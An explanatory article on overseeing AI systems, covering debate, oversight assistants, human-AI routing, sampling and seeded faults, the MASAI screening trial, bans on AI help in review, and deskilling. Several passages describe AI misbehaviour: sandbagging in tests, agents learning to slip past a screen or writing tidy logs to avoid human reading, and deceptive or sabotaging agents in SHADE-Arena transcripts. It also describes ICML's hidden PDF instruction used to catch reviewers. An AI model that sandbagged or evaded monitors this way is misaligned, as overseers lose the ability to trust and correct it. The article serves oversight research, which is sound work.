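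In this arrangement, an opponent's failure to find a fault is better evidence than an ordinary report of no faults, because the opponent had a reason to look for them. That reason disappears if the two debaters collude. If the debaters are copies of the same model, they may also miss the same faults.

The experimental results are mixed. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people judge answers to questions about stories they could not read. Human debaters could read the stories and show the judges verified quotations. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% of the time after hearing from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer in half of the cases. However, an adviser who is wrong that often is a weak baseline.

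Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used AI models as both debaters and judges in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). Debate again beat a single adviser of this kind. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters could quote a text the judge couldn't see, and gave mixed results otherwise. This suggests that much of the benefit came from the quotations. The more recent experiment on illegal content by Sekwenz and colleagues also found that opposing arguments protect people from wrong advice, but nobody in it could reply to an argument or narrow the dispute.

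Debate has a theoretical problem too. A dishonest debater can build an argument from so many plausible steps that nobody can find the false one, not even an honest opponent who knows the conclusion is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes that one debater break the claim into smaller ones while the other estimates how likely each is to be true. Under certain assumptions about how stable the arguments are, the honest side can then win without needing far more computing power than its opponent. This mathematical result doesn't establish that human judges would reach better verdicts.

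### Assistants built for oversight

General-purpose models may be poor overseers because nobody trained them for the job. In 2026, Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of the AI research non-profit Transluce, proposed training specialised assistants on oversight tasks where findings are hard to make but easy to check. For example, finding a prompt that makes a chat model encourage self-harm can take a huge search. Once an assistant has found one, anybody can send it to the model and read the answer.

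Explanations can be tested by how well they help predict what they describe. Transluce's researchers had earlier trained a model to describe what activates a particular neuron in a language model, such as mentions of a certain topic. To score each description, they had another model use it to predict the neuron's activity on various texts, then compared the predictions with the real activity. A bad description leads to bad predictions however well it reads. The specialised model was small but produced better descriptions than GPT-4. Steinhardt accepts that it probably learned, to some extent, to write descriptions that suited the predicting model, although the high-scoring ones also looked better when people checked a sample.

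To evaluate a complete assistant, Steinhardt suggests testing whether a person who has used it can correctly answer questions about the model they are overseeing. This test would expose an explanation that feels helpful but leaves the person no better informed.

Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* describes how to build such an assistant. The assistant would turn a plain-language question into a program that people can run. For example, the question might be when a model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately does worse in tests. The program would generate tasks of a given kind, give them to the model with and without a label announcing a safety evaluation, and have another AI rate the answers from 0 to 10. If answers to the unlabelled tasks scored more than 1.5 points higher on average, the program would report sandbagging on that kind of task. The assistant would search for the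 kinds of task that produce this result.

Transluce would train the assistant to predict the results of about 100,000 such programs, with about 10,000 different inputs for each. Running a program gives the true result, so the training data can't contain wrong answers about what the program does. The programs themselves could still be misleading, so human raters would judge whether each program and its explanation capture the original question. Different people would evaluate the finished assistant. No results yet show that this plan works at that scale.

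A person who runs the sandbagging program can confirm the difference in scores without trusting the assistant. They still have to trust the AI that rated the answers, or read a sample themselves, and agree that 1.5 points is a sensible threshold. As with the Riemann hypothesis, people also have to read the statement being checked, and here it is much more open to dispute.

One reader objected that Steinhardt's proposal seems to assume the evaluated model will not resist. More capable models could learn to deceive even a very good overseer, especially if developers use the overseer's findings in training and so teach the model what escapes notice. Keeping the overseer out of training would give the model less to learn from, but would also make the overseer less useful. Steinhardt replied that a sufficiently powerful overseer should catch a deceptive model, and that a small specialised assistant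 is less likely than a frontier model to develop strange aims.

The objection has much more force against a clean result than against a finding. If the program shows a large drop in quality under the safety label, people can check it by repeating the experiment, even if the model had a reason to hide it. But a model that recognised the tasks as artificial could underperform both with and without the label. The scores would then match, the program would report no drop, and rerunning it would only reproduce that result.

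### Judgements that stay judgements

Transluce's plan depends on the hypothesis that people can express any well-defined question about a model as a program of this kind. Many of the questions that matter most to overseers are not well defined, such as whether a chatbot should tell a frightened patient the odds of survival before the patient asks. An assistant can find out how often the chatbot does this and how patients react, but those facts don't determine what the chatbot should do.

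An overseer can partly check an agent's intentions. If an agent deletes a log, the overseer can confirm the deletion, find out whether the disk was full, and rerun the task with plenty of disk space. If the agent still deletes the log, lack of space was probably not the reason. The agent might be hiding something, or it might have learned from untidy examples that logs are clutter. Further experiments can rule out explanations, but somebody has to think of the explanations and decide when to stop testing.

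Overall safety is harder still, because it covers everything a model might do, including in situations nobody has described. For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians could agree on the few lines that state it and leave 17 million to a machine. Nobody has written the corresponding lines for "this model is safe to release". Developers can instead ask narrower questions they know how to check, such as whether the model can copy itself to another computer under stated conditions. But someone still has to judge whether those questions together cover enough of what could go wrong.

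## Dividing the work between people and AI

Even when an assistant's help is easy to check, people can run out of time to check it. An overseer can instead divide the cases between people and AI, or have both judge the same cases independently.

### Four ways to share the cases

In routing by confidence, the AI judges every case. Its verdict is final when its confidence is high enough, and people judge the rest. In screening, the AI flags suspicious cases and people read only those. A transcript that the AI classifies as harmful with high confidence therefore goes to a person under screening but not under routing.

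In two other designs, a person judges every case. In the first, the person records a verdict before seeing the AI's and can then revise it. In the second, the person and the AI give separate verdicts, and somebody examines the cases where they disagree.

| Design | Danger it reduces | Danger it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Routing by AI confidence | Too much to read, and over-reliance if people don't see the AI's verdict | Nobody reads the AI's confident mistakes |
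| AI screen, then human reading | Too much to read | Nobody reads what the screen misses or hides |
| Human verdict first | Over-reliance and loss of skill | People may give way once they see the AI's verdict |
| Separate verdicts, compared afterwards | Over-reliance, and an assistant covering up faults that people can see | Faults that both miss |

Jain and colleagues needed routing to reach 91.3% in fact-checking. Without it, people using the assistant did better than people working without it, but worse than the AI alone. Routing requires an AI whose accuracy rises with its confidence, and the researchers expect overseers to keep adjusting the threshold as people and AI change.

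Recording the human verdict before the reviewer sees the AI's opinion lets others check what changed afterward. If a reviewer changes 40 verdicts in a month from "harmful" to "safe" after seeing the AI's opinion, a colleague can reread those 40 transcripts. But recording the first verdict doesn't make people stick to it. Recchia and colleagues' participants all answered before they saw the AI's view, and those who then read it still ended up no more accurate than the AI.

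Breast cancer screening shows how people and AI can judge the same case separately. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently and a consensus conference may settle the result, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The ScreenTrustCAD study added AI as a third reader and hid its results from the radiologists. Scans above a set risk score went to the conference even if neither radiologist had flagged them, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. An AI used this way can add cases to the discussion but can't remove any that a person has raised.

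A person may also be a better second judge than another AI. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people with two models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. The errors of people and a model had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for the two models. By the joint-miss formula, fewer faults would get past a person and a model than past two models of similar accuracy.

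The last two designs take as much human time as unassisted review, so neither could cover a million transcripts, but an overseer can use them on the transcripts that people do read. If readers know that an AI screen flagged every transcript they are given, they already know how the AI classified each one. The overseer can mix in unflagged transcripts and hide which are which, so that readers have to judge each one themselves.

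### When the AI doesn't know it is wrong

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested routing on 1,886 items from nine sources. Most were questions about facts, long stories, puzzles or graduate-level science. The other 306 were transcripts of an AI assistant at work, and raters had to decide whether its behaviour was suspicious. The researchers had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answer each item 20 times and took its most common answer. They also collected answers from 420 people hired online and used the majority answer of up to three people per item.

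The researchers left one source out of the routing test because the AI got 98.3% of its items right. They used 40% of the remaining items to set the confidence thresholds and tested the routing rules on the other 952. On those, people were right 49.9% of the time and the AI 68.9%. The best routing rule scored 69.3%. It got about four more items right than the AI alone, a difference that could easily be luck.

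Part of the reason is that there was little to gain. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect router would have scored about 78%. The actual rules gave 93% to 99% of items to the AI and identified very few of the items on which people would have corrected it.

A confidence figure can be accurate on average and still be useless for finding mistakes. Suppose an AI says it is 77% sure of every verdict, and 77% of its verdicts are right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it is the same for right and wrong verdicts. GPT-5-mini's confidence on the deception transcripts was about this uninformative. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of measuring or adjusting it, and all were close to a coin toss at ranking a right verdict above a wrong one. Adjusting the figures can't fix this, because it adds no information about which verdicts are wrong. The worst results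 were on transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a test in which agents pursue a secret harmful task alongside their official one. GPT-5-mini misjudged about 40% of those transcripts while remaining highly confident.

On other kinds of items, low confidence pointed to mistakes, but people often made mistakes there too. On the 122 test items among the AI's least confident answers, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and the human majority 35.2%. But in the fact-checking experiment, the human majority beat the AI by almost 11 points on the sentences where the AI had low confidence. A router therefore has to find the cases where people do better than the AI, and low AI confidence is only a rough guide to which cases those are.

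Dividing cases by subject might work better. In one set of deception transcripts, people caught an AI tutor that was steering its user towards finding a researcher's email address, while the AI reviewer was better at catching suspicious links. Xu and colleagues suggest sending social manipulation to people and technical threats to AI. Shi and colleagues found that routing by content picked up more of people's useful corrections than one confidence-based method, but also replaced more of the AI's correct answers with wrong human ones.

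Their follow-up left more room for routing to improve accuracy. On its 3,957 items, people and Sonnet were about equally accurate, at 62.5% and 65.3%, and people were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of assistance, each with several routing rules. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, routing scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the people or the AI alone.

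Both experiments used online raters instead of specialists. The "unassisted" people in the first could also look things up with other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively. Some of their errors may have come from AI, which would make people and AI look more alike than they are. Better raters could increase the possible gain from routing, but the router would still need a way to identify the cases that people judge better than AI.

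### Two suggestions, or many small questions

Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the items on which the AI was least confident. Some people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Others saw the question split into smaller ones. The AI answered those on which it was confident, asked the person the rest, and combined the answers into a final one.

| Help given | Right when the AI was right (46 items) | Right when the AI was wrong (76 items) |
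|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two candidate answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Question split into parts | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing two candidate answers from the AI raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers think a suggestion helps when it makes the answer easier to check. Someone who missed a detail in a long story can go back and look for it once they have a specific answer to test. But on a tedious puzzle, people may accept a wrong suggestion to avoid the work that would have exposed it. When the AI was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time, and only 22% of the answers they adopted were right.

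Offering a second answer helped less than one might hope, partly because people tended to settle on the first. Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing three candidates in random order without the AI's confidence, but this didn't help much. In one set of deception transcripts where the AI's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11% of those who chose a candidate chose the right one. Across all the items that Sonnet got wrong, the human majority was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with the three candidates. Raters also recognised detailed unsafe plans as unsafe less often, with accuracy falling from 89.7% to 81.2%. Different people rated under each condition, and the researchers did not treat the comparison as a controlled experiment, so some of these differences may have other causes.

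Splitting questions helped with facts that people could look up one at a time, but not with deception. The method got all 17 deception transcripts among the test set's low-confidence items wrong, while the human majority had been right on nine of them without help.

The AI had divided up the wrong question, asking about the subject matter of the transcripts instead of whether the behaviour in them was suspicious. In one transcript, a tutor secretly tries to get its user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The AI split this into ten questions about gardening, including weeds, ground cover and how to keep cats away. In another, an agent moves money to an unauthorised account. The AI produced 14 questions about things like spreadsheet columns and payment checks, then answered them all confidently without asking the person anything.

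The researchers propose telling the AI to ask, for each part of a transcript, whether the assistant's behaviour fits its stated goal. This would at least focus the AI on the right question, but deception often shows only when the parts are compared with each other. A payment can have the correct amount, date and format and still go to an account the user never approved, so somebody has to compare it with the original instructions.

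### Checking what the screen passed

In the earlier example, a company has a million transcripts, 100 of them harmful. Suppose an AI screen flags 10,000 transcripts, including 90 of the harmful ones. People can read all of these. The other 990,000 include the ten harmful transcripts the screen missed, and the company wants to know whether it can trust the screen enough to leave all 990,000 unread.

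An obvious check is for people to read some of them at random. Reading 3,000 takes 500 hours and, by the sampling formula, gives about a 3% chance of finding at least one of the ten. The company should expect a clean sample from a screen this good.

But the company should also expect a clean sample if the screen is useless. If the screen had missed all 100 harmful transcripts, the same 3,000 readings would have only about a 26% chance of including at least one of them. The flagged transcripts would contain no harm either, so the company might conclude that its agents had behaved well. If it initially thought it equally likely that there was no harm at all and that the screen had missed 100 harmful transcripts, then after 3,000 clean readings it should still see about a 42% chance that the screen had missed them. For a 95% chance of finding one of the 100, people would again have to read about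 30,000 transcripts, three times as many as the screen flagged.

So random human checks alone can't vouch for a screen against rare harms, though they can still expose common failures.

The company could also choose which passed transcripts to read. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on medical research that took a similar approach, using AI to pick out women who had normal mammograms but a high risk of cancer. Among these women, the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower in those who had an extra MRI scan.

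A second screen could rank the 990,000 transcripts that the first one passed. If its top 3,000 included five of the ten harmful transcripts that the first screen missed, people would read those five in the same 500 hours. A random 3,000 would contain an average of 0.03 missed harmful transcripts. But a second screen with the same blind spots as the first would rank the missed transcripts low, and the company would learn nothing from reading its top 3,000. A random sample is much less likely to include missed transcripts than the top 3,000 from a good second screen, but it doesn't depend on any AI's judgement.

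### Planting known faults

Because real harm is rare, the company can test the screen with seeded faults, which are known faults planted among real cases to measure how many a reviewer catches. Suppose the company writes 100 harmful transcripts, mixes them with the million real ones, and finds that the screen flags 90. The screen's true catch rate on faults like these is then probably between 82% and 95%. If people also read the 90 planted transcripts that the screen flags, the test adds only about 15 hours of reading. Far fewer planted faults would be enough to quickly identify a useless screen.

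People can also use seeded faults to estimate how much real harm the screen missed. If the screen catches 90% of harmful transcripts and people find 90 real ones among its flags, there were probably about 100 in total, so the screen missed about ten.

That estimate assumes the real faults are as easy to catch as the planted ones. Suppose 60 of the 100 real harmful transcripts resemble the planted ones, and the screen catches 54 of them. The other 40 involve a trick nobody at the company has thought of, and the screen catches none. The company would find 54 harmful transcripts, divide by 90%, and conclude that there were 60 in all. It would think it had missed six when it had missed 46.

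The people who plant the faults also decide how hard they are to find. For their deception tests, Xu and colleagues used transcripts in which an AI had been instructed to deceive or sabotage, much like planted faults. They removed the AI's written reasoning because it would have made the deception too easy to detect. Of the deceptive transcripts, they kept only those in which the deception had worked, for example because the user had clicked the link. These choices are sensible for a hard test, but the same reviewers would have had a different catch rate if the choices had been different.

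About two-thirds of those transcripts were deceptive, so raters had good reason to be suspicious. Only one in 111 of the 10,000 flagged transcripts is harmful, so people reading them may be much less alert. The company can measure this by also planting faults among the flagged transcripts and counting how many the readers dismiss as false alarms. It has to keep the planted faults secret from the readers, and from the screen too if the screen might behave better when it detects a test.

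### One radiologist instead of two

The best evidence on dividing work with AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either Sweden's standard practice, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or a system in which AI replaced the second reader for most women.

The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity,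 and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. But finding more cancers isn't necessarily an improvement, because some would never have harmed the patient. The main test was therefore how many women had interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. By December 2025, every participant had completed two years of follow-up, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

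The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a plausible range of 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial met its goal but didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which reprints The Lancet's press release, presents the 12% as a reduction without giving this range.

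Screening found 76 more cancers in the group with AI, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not otherwise have been found within two years. Some might have appeared later and been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. Later screening rounds should help to tell these apart. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the trial didn't set out to measure deaths from breast cancer or the diagnosis of harmless cancers.

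The MASAI trial removed the second radiologist for most women and gave the remaining radiologist an AI's opinion. The results show that this arrangement worked, but not how much each change contributed or how well radiologists did when the AI was wrong. Sánchez cites smaller studies in which readers became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. If that happened in MASAI too, other improvements were large enough to make up for it.

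At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial is not evidence for leaving cases unread. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a Norwegian study that used past scans to test that further step. It estimated that having radiologists read only the scans the AI rated high-risk could cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. The 2.7% does not count cancers that the original readers missed. In other Norwegian data, the AI gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% for an older version, but both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers. The new version had not improved on the cancers that people had missed, although some of those may not have been visible at the time.

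### When the thing examined can adapt

MASAI could count missed cancers because most of them eventually cause symptoms that lead to a diagnosis, whatever the screening result was. A hidden fault in an AI system may never be discovered, so an overseer usually has no equivalent of the interval cancer count. Cancer was also more than 70 times as common in the trial as harm is in the transcript example. To observe as many harmful cases as MASAI had cancers, researchers would need nearly eight million transcripts and some independent way of identifying the harmful ones.

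Training can also change an AI model in exactly the ways that get its behaviour past the screen, whereas tumours don't adapt to which scans get a second reader. The patients and equipment may change over the years, which is why Kristina Lång, who led the trial, wants continuous monitoring, but they don't change in response to the screen.

Suppose the 100 harmful transcripts involve ten kinds of misconduct, with ten transcripts of each. The screen always catches nine of the kinds and never the tenth. The company then trains its agents to avoid whatever the screen flags. In the best case, the nine kinds disappear, and the next million transcripts contain only ten harmful ones. In the worst case, the agents learn to reach the same ends by the tenth method, and the next million still contain 100. In both cases, the company sees no flags on the harmful transcripts that remain.

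The old seeded faults wouldn't reveal the difference, because the screen hasn't changed and would still catch 90% of them. A catch rate measured before training is therefore weak evidence of the screen's value afterwards, and the company needs new seeded faults, preferably from people who have tried to find ways past the screen. Even after a result as solid as MASAI's, the company would need to repeat the test each time it retrained its agents.

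This can happen without an agent planning it. Wen and colleagues' models became better at misleading people because training rewarded answers that people approved. Shi and colleagues warn that the same can happen when people review outputs with AI help, since feedback that repeats the AI's errors may reward unsafe behaviour. An agent that does plan could go further under routing by writing tidy logs that make the AI judge confident, and so choosing which of its actions no person reads.

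Random human checks have one advantage here, because an agent can't predict which transcripts people will read. But if people read 3,000 of the 990,000 passed transcripts, each has only a 0.3% chance of being read, which would hardly discourage an agent that needed to misbehave just once.

The company could also keep a second screen out of training and use it only for measurement. If the first screen stopped flagging anything while the second still flagged harm, the agents would probably have learned to get past the first screen without becoming safer. But if the company then retrained the agents until the second screen flagged nothing either, that screen would have become part of training too, and the company would need a new one for measurement.

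## Whether a rule against AI help can be kept

Several ways of dividing the work require some people to judge without AI. For example, a random sample can reveal what an AI screen missed, but only if the people who read the sample don't consult another AI. An overseer can easily forbid this, but the rule is harder to follow because readers have AI on their phones, in their search engines and in much of their office software.

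### What a ban would have to cover

Suppose a company asks a reviewer to read an agent's transcript without AI and decide whether the agent did anything harmful. The reviewer looks up an unfamiliar command, and the search engine shows an AI-written answer above the results. They open the agent's code in an editor that displays an AI's explanation of each function. Then they write down their reasons in a word processor that suggests better sentences. They have never opened a chatbot, and whether they have broken the rule depends on how much it covers:

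| What the ban covers | What AI may still do | Where the ban is hard to apply |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict | Find, translate and explain material | An explanation can contain a judgement |
| The verdict and the evidence | Work in the background of ordinary tools, such as a search engine's ranking | Some tools show AI summaries that nobody asked for |
| The verdict, the evidence and every tool that prepares it | Nothing | Reviewers often can't tell which software contains AI |

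In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two policies restricting how its peer reviewers could use language models. The stricter policy forbade models at every stage of reviewing, except for "inadvertent use" in tools such as web search and spelling checkers. The looser policy banned using them to judge a paper. Reviewers could ask a model to explain a concept, find related papers or polish a finished review, but not to summarise the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses or suggest questions for the authors.

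Both policies are hard to apply in borderline cases. The first time a reviewer sees an AI summary above their search results, they have used AI inadvertently, but by the tenth time they know it will be there and may be searching in order to read it. The looser policy allows a reviewer to ask whether a theorem would still hold if a certain function were unbounded. If the model's answer is no, and the paper never says that the function is bounded, the reviewer has obtained a criticism of the paper by asking a permitted question.

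A ban on AI verdicts may be enough if an overseer mainly fears that reviewers will copy wrong verdicts. An overseer who fears collusion also has to keep the assistant away from the evidence, because the assistant could hide a fault by leaving it out of a summary. If the ban covered every tool, banning spelling checkers would gain almost nothing, but banning AI translation could matter because a model could drop the one incriminating sentence from a transcript.

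### Confidentiality is a separate reason

In *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023), the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, barred scientists who review grant applications from using generative AI to analyse them or write critiques. Its stated reason is confidentiality, since a reviewer who pastes an application into an online tool can't know where the text will end up or who will see it. Reviewers must sign a statement that they understand and will follow the rule. NIH may make exceptions for technology people need for accessibility if they ask beforehand. NIH restated the ban in *Apply Responsibly* (2025).

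STM Publishing News' *Science funding agencies say no to using AI for peer review* reports that a letter from researchers calling AI-written grant reviews "a dangerous precedent" probably helped to prompt the ban. The Australian Research Council issued a similar ban in July 2023 after learning of reviews that ChatGPT had apparently written.

The two reasons don't always apply together. If a model runs offline on the reviewer's own computer, the application stays secret and confidentiality gives no reason to forbid it, but the reviewer can still adopt the model's opinion instead of forming one. The US National Science Foundation's rule, which the University of Rochester's *Notice to research community* (2023) quotes, forbids reviewers to upload proposals to "non-approved" AI tools. That rule alone would not stop a reviewer from having an approved tool write the whole critique. ICML's looser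 policy addresses both problems. Reviewers may upload papers only to models that don't train on the data and that limit how long they keep it, and they may not delegate their judgement even to those models.

A confidentiality rule can make AI oversight less independent. Transcripts often contain customers' data or the company's own code, so the assistant least likely to leak them is one that runs on the company's own servers. That assistant will often be the evaluated model or a model closely related to it, which is more likely than an outside model to have the same blind spots as the evaluated model.

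### How ICML caught its reviewers

ICML's strict policy had a better chance of being followed than most bans, because the organisers applied it only to reviewers who had asked for it or said they would accept either policy. Even so, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that 506 of these reviewers used a language model, in 795 reviews.

To detect this, the organisers compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They then added invisible text to the paper's PDF instructing any language model to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted in its answer, the review would contain both phrases. A person checked every flagged review, and the organisers put the chance of wrongly accusing even one reviewer at 1 in 10,000.

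The method is much more likely to miss AI use than to flag a review wrongly. Reviewers could remove the instruction, reword the model's answer or use a model that ignored the instruction, and the trick was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. In tests, most models obeyed the instruction over 80% of the time, so the 795 detections suggest that up to about 1,000 reviews were pasted from a chatbot, plus an unknown number by more careful users. The 795 were about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews by people whose policy allowed some AI help, so the rate among people under the strict ban was higher.

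ICML could punish reviewers because many of them had also submitted papers. If the reviewer nominated on a submission broke the rule, ICML rejected that submission. It rejected 497 papers for this reason, about 2% of all submissions. It also deleted the offending reviews and removed the 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews. Agarwal and colleagues stress that they were not judging the quality of the reviews.

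An overseer could hide similar instructions in transcripts, but this would catch only reviewers who write long answers, because the phrases can't appear in a simple choice between "safe" and "harmful". To check reviewers who only make that choice, the overseer could mix in 20 cases that popular AI models get wrong and most people get right. An unassisted reviewer with 80% accuracy on these cases would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting eight or fewer right, while someone who copied the models would get hardly any right. Such cases will become harder to find as models improve.

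ICLR, another AI conference, allowed reviewers to use language models for its 2026 reviews but required them to disclose any use and take responsibility for the output. This policy is easier to follow than a ban, but it depends on reviewers telling the truth.

### Paid raters and "human" labels

People paid by the task have an obvious reason to use AI. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise medical abstracts (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They trained a model to recognise ChatGPT's summaries and checked its results against the workers' keystrokes. The job was tedious for people but easy for a chatbot, so AI use was likely.

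Two later studies tested more typical work. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones on both Mechanical Turk and Prolific. They counted a response as suspected AI use if the participant admitted using AI or if the participant's copying and pasting suggested it. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, had more direct evidence. They matched ChatGPT histories donated by 408 Prolific workers with records of the workers' jobs, and used an AI model to classify the conversations. The model's classifications agreed fairly well with people's on a sample of 100 submissions.

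| Study | Platform and period | Share with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | 33–46% of 46 summaries |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, summer 2025 | 83.7% of 49 people |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, summer 2025 | 8% of 50 people |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, December 2022 to February 2026 | 1% of 712,930 submissions |

The choice of platform seems to matter a lot. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants in the drone survey had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together. The 8% on Prolific is only four people, so the 1% is a better guide to that platform. But the 1% counts only ChatGPT, and about three-quarters of the workers who donated their histories also used another AI service more than once a month. On the other hand, all 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly, so they may rely on it more than other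 workers.

Of those workers, 68% had used ChatGPT on at least one job, but 21 of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. A project that happens to recruit several of these heavy users could therefore get far more than 1% of its labels from AI.

A company that describes its labels as human often knows only that it paid people to submit them. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers, 100 of whom had paid online workers for written answers, including 58 who had done so to evaluate the outputs of AI models. Forty-four had noticed AI use in their data. Most of them excluded or labelled the affected answers, but six kept some without any special treatment. Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in the survey itself.

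Secret AI use is especially damaging in experiments on AI assistance. In the earlier invented example, people working alone caught 70% of an AI's errors, and people with its advice caught 40%. Suppose 30% of the unassisted group secretly copy the same AI's verdicts and so catch none of its errors. The group will catch only 49% of the errors, and the harm from advice will appear to be 9 points instead of 30. If only 1% copy, the group will catch 69.3%, which hardly changes the result. The distortion would also be smaller if the people who copied used a different AI that made different mistakes.

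On Prolific, workers had little financial reason to obey a ban. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 submissions in which workers had used ChatGPT despite an explicit ban and a payment decision had already been made. The workers were paid for all 60. About half of all assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's AI detector doesn't check.

When Xu and Malkin asked people on Prolific not to use AI, suspected use fell from four people in 50 to none, which could be chance. When they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29% of the responses were now of low quality, with answers such as "yes" to open questions. Asking people on Prolific afterwards whether they had used AI didn't help, because everyone denied it, including the five people across the three versions of the survey whose copying and pasting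 was suspicious.

AI agents sometimes obeyed the ban. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three agents that control a web browser to fill in the survey that respondents were asked to complete without AI. Claude and Gemini each refused in all 30 attempts, while Perplexity completed the survey in seven of its 30. An overseer can't count on such refusals, because a rater could choose another agent or copy AI answers in by hand.

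Companies can enforce the rule more easily with their own staff than with anonymous workers at home. They can provide computers with no AI assistant on them, and staff who break the rule risk their jobs. Someone could still cheat by photographing the screen with a phone, but that takes more effort than opening another tab, as a worker at home can.

### Knowing whether the help helps

Even if AI assistance seems to improve reviews, an overseer needs some unassisted work to measure the improvement. NeurIPS, a third AI conference, designed an experiment for 2026 to make this comparison. For each paper, it randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work without AI, with a chat model they can use more or less freely, or with the same model and more structured guidance. Senior reviewers then assess the reviews without knowing how each reviewer worked. If every reviewer already used AI, the organisers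 could compare the two kinds of assistance but not tell whether either was better than none.

Jain and colleagues' results with practised raters showed that an overseer has to repeat the comparison between reviewers working with and without AI when the reviewers, the assistant or the evaluated model change. Repeating it requires people who still work without AI, or who have kept the skill to go back to doing so.

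### Whether skill fades without practice

*The oversight paradox*, from the World Economic Forum, argues that people keep the ability to oversee an AI system by practising the work it now does for them. It recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot. The argument is plausible, but the best-known evidence for it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

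Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen, and had it on some days and off on others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from about three months before the software arrived and three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

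Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. After it arrived, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

But the researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They could not adjust for differences that nobody recorded, though, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients. Sánchez adds that a general trend or the time of year could have contributed, since one period was mostly autumn and the other mostly winter. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre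 Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

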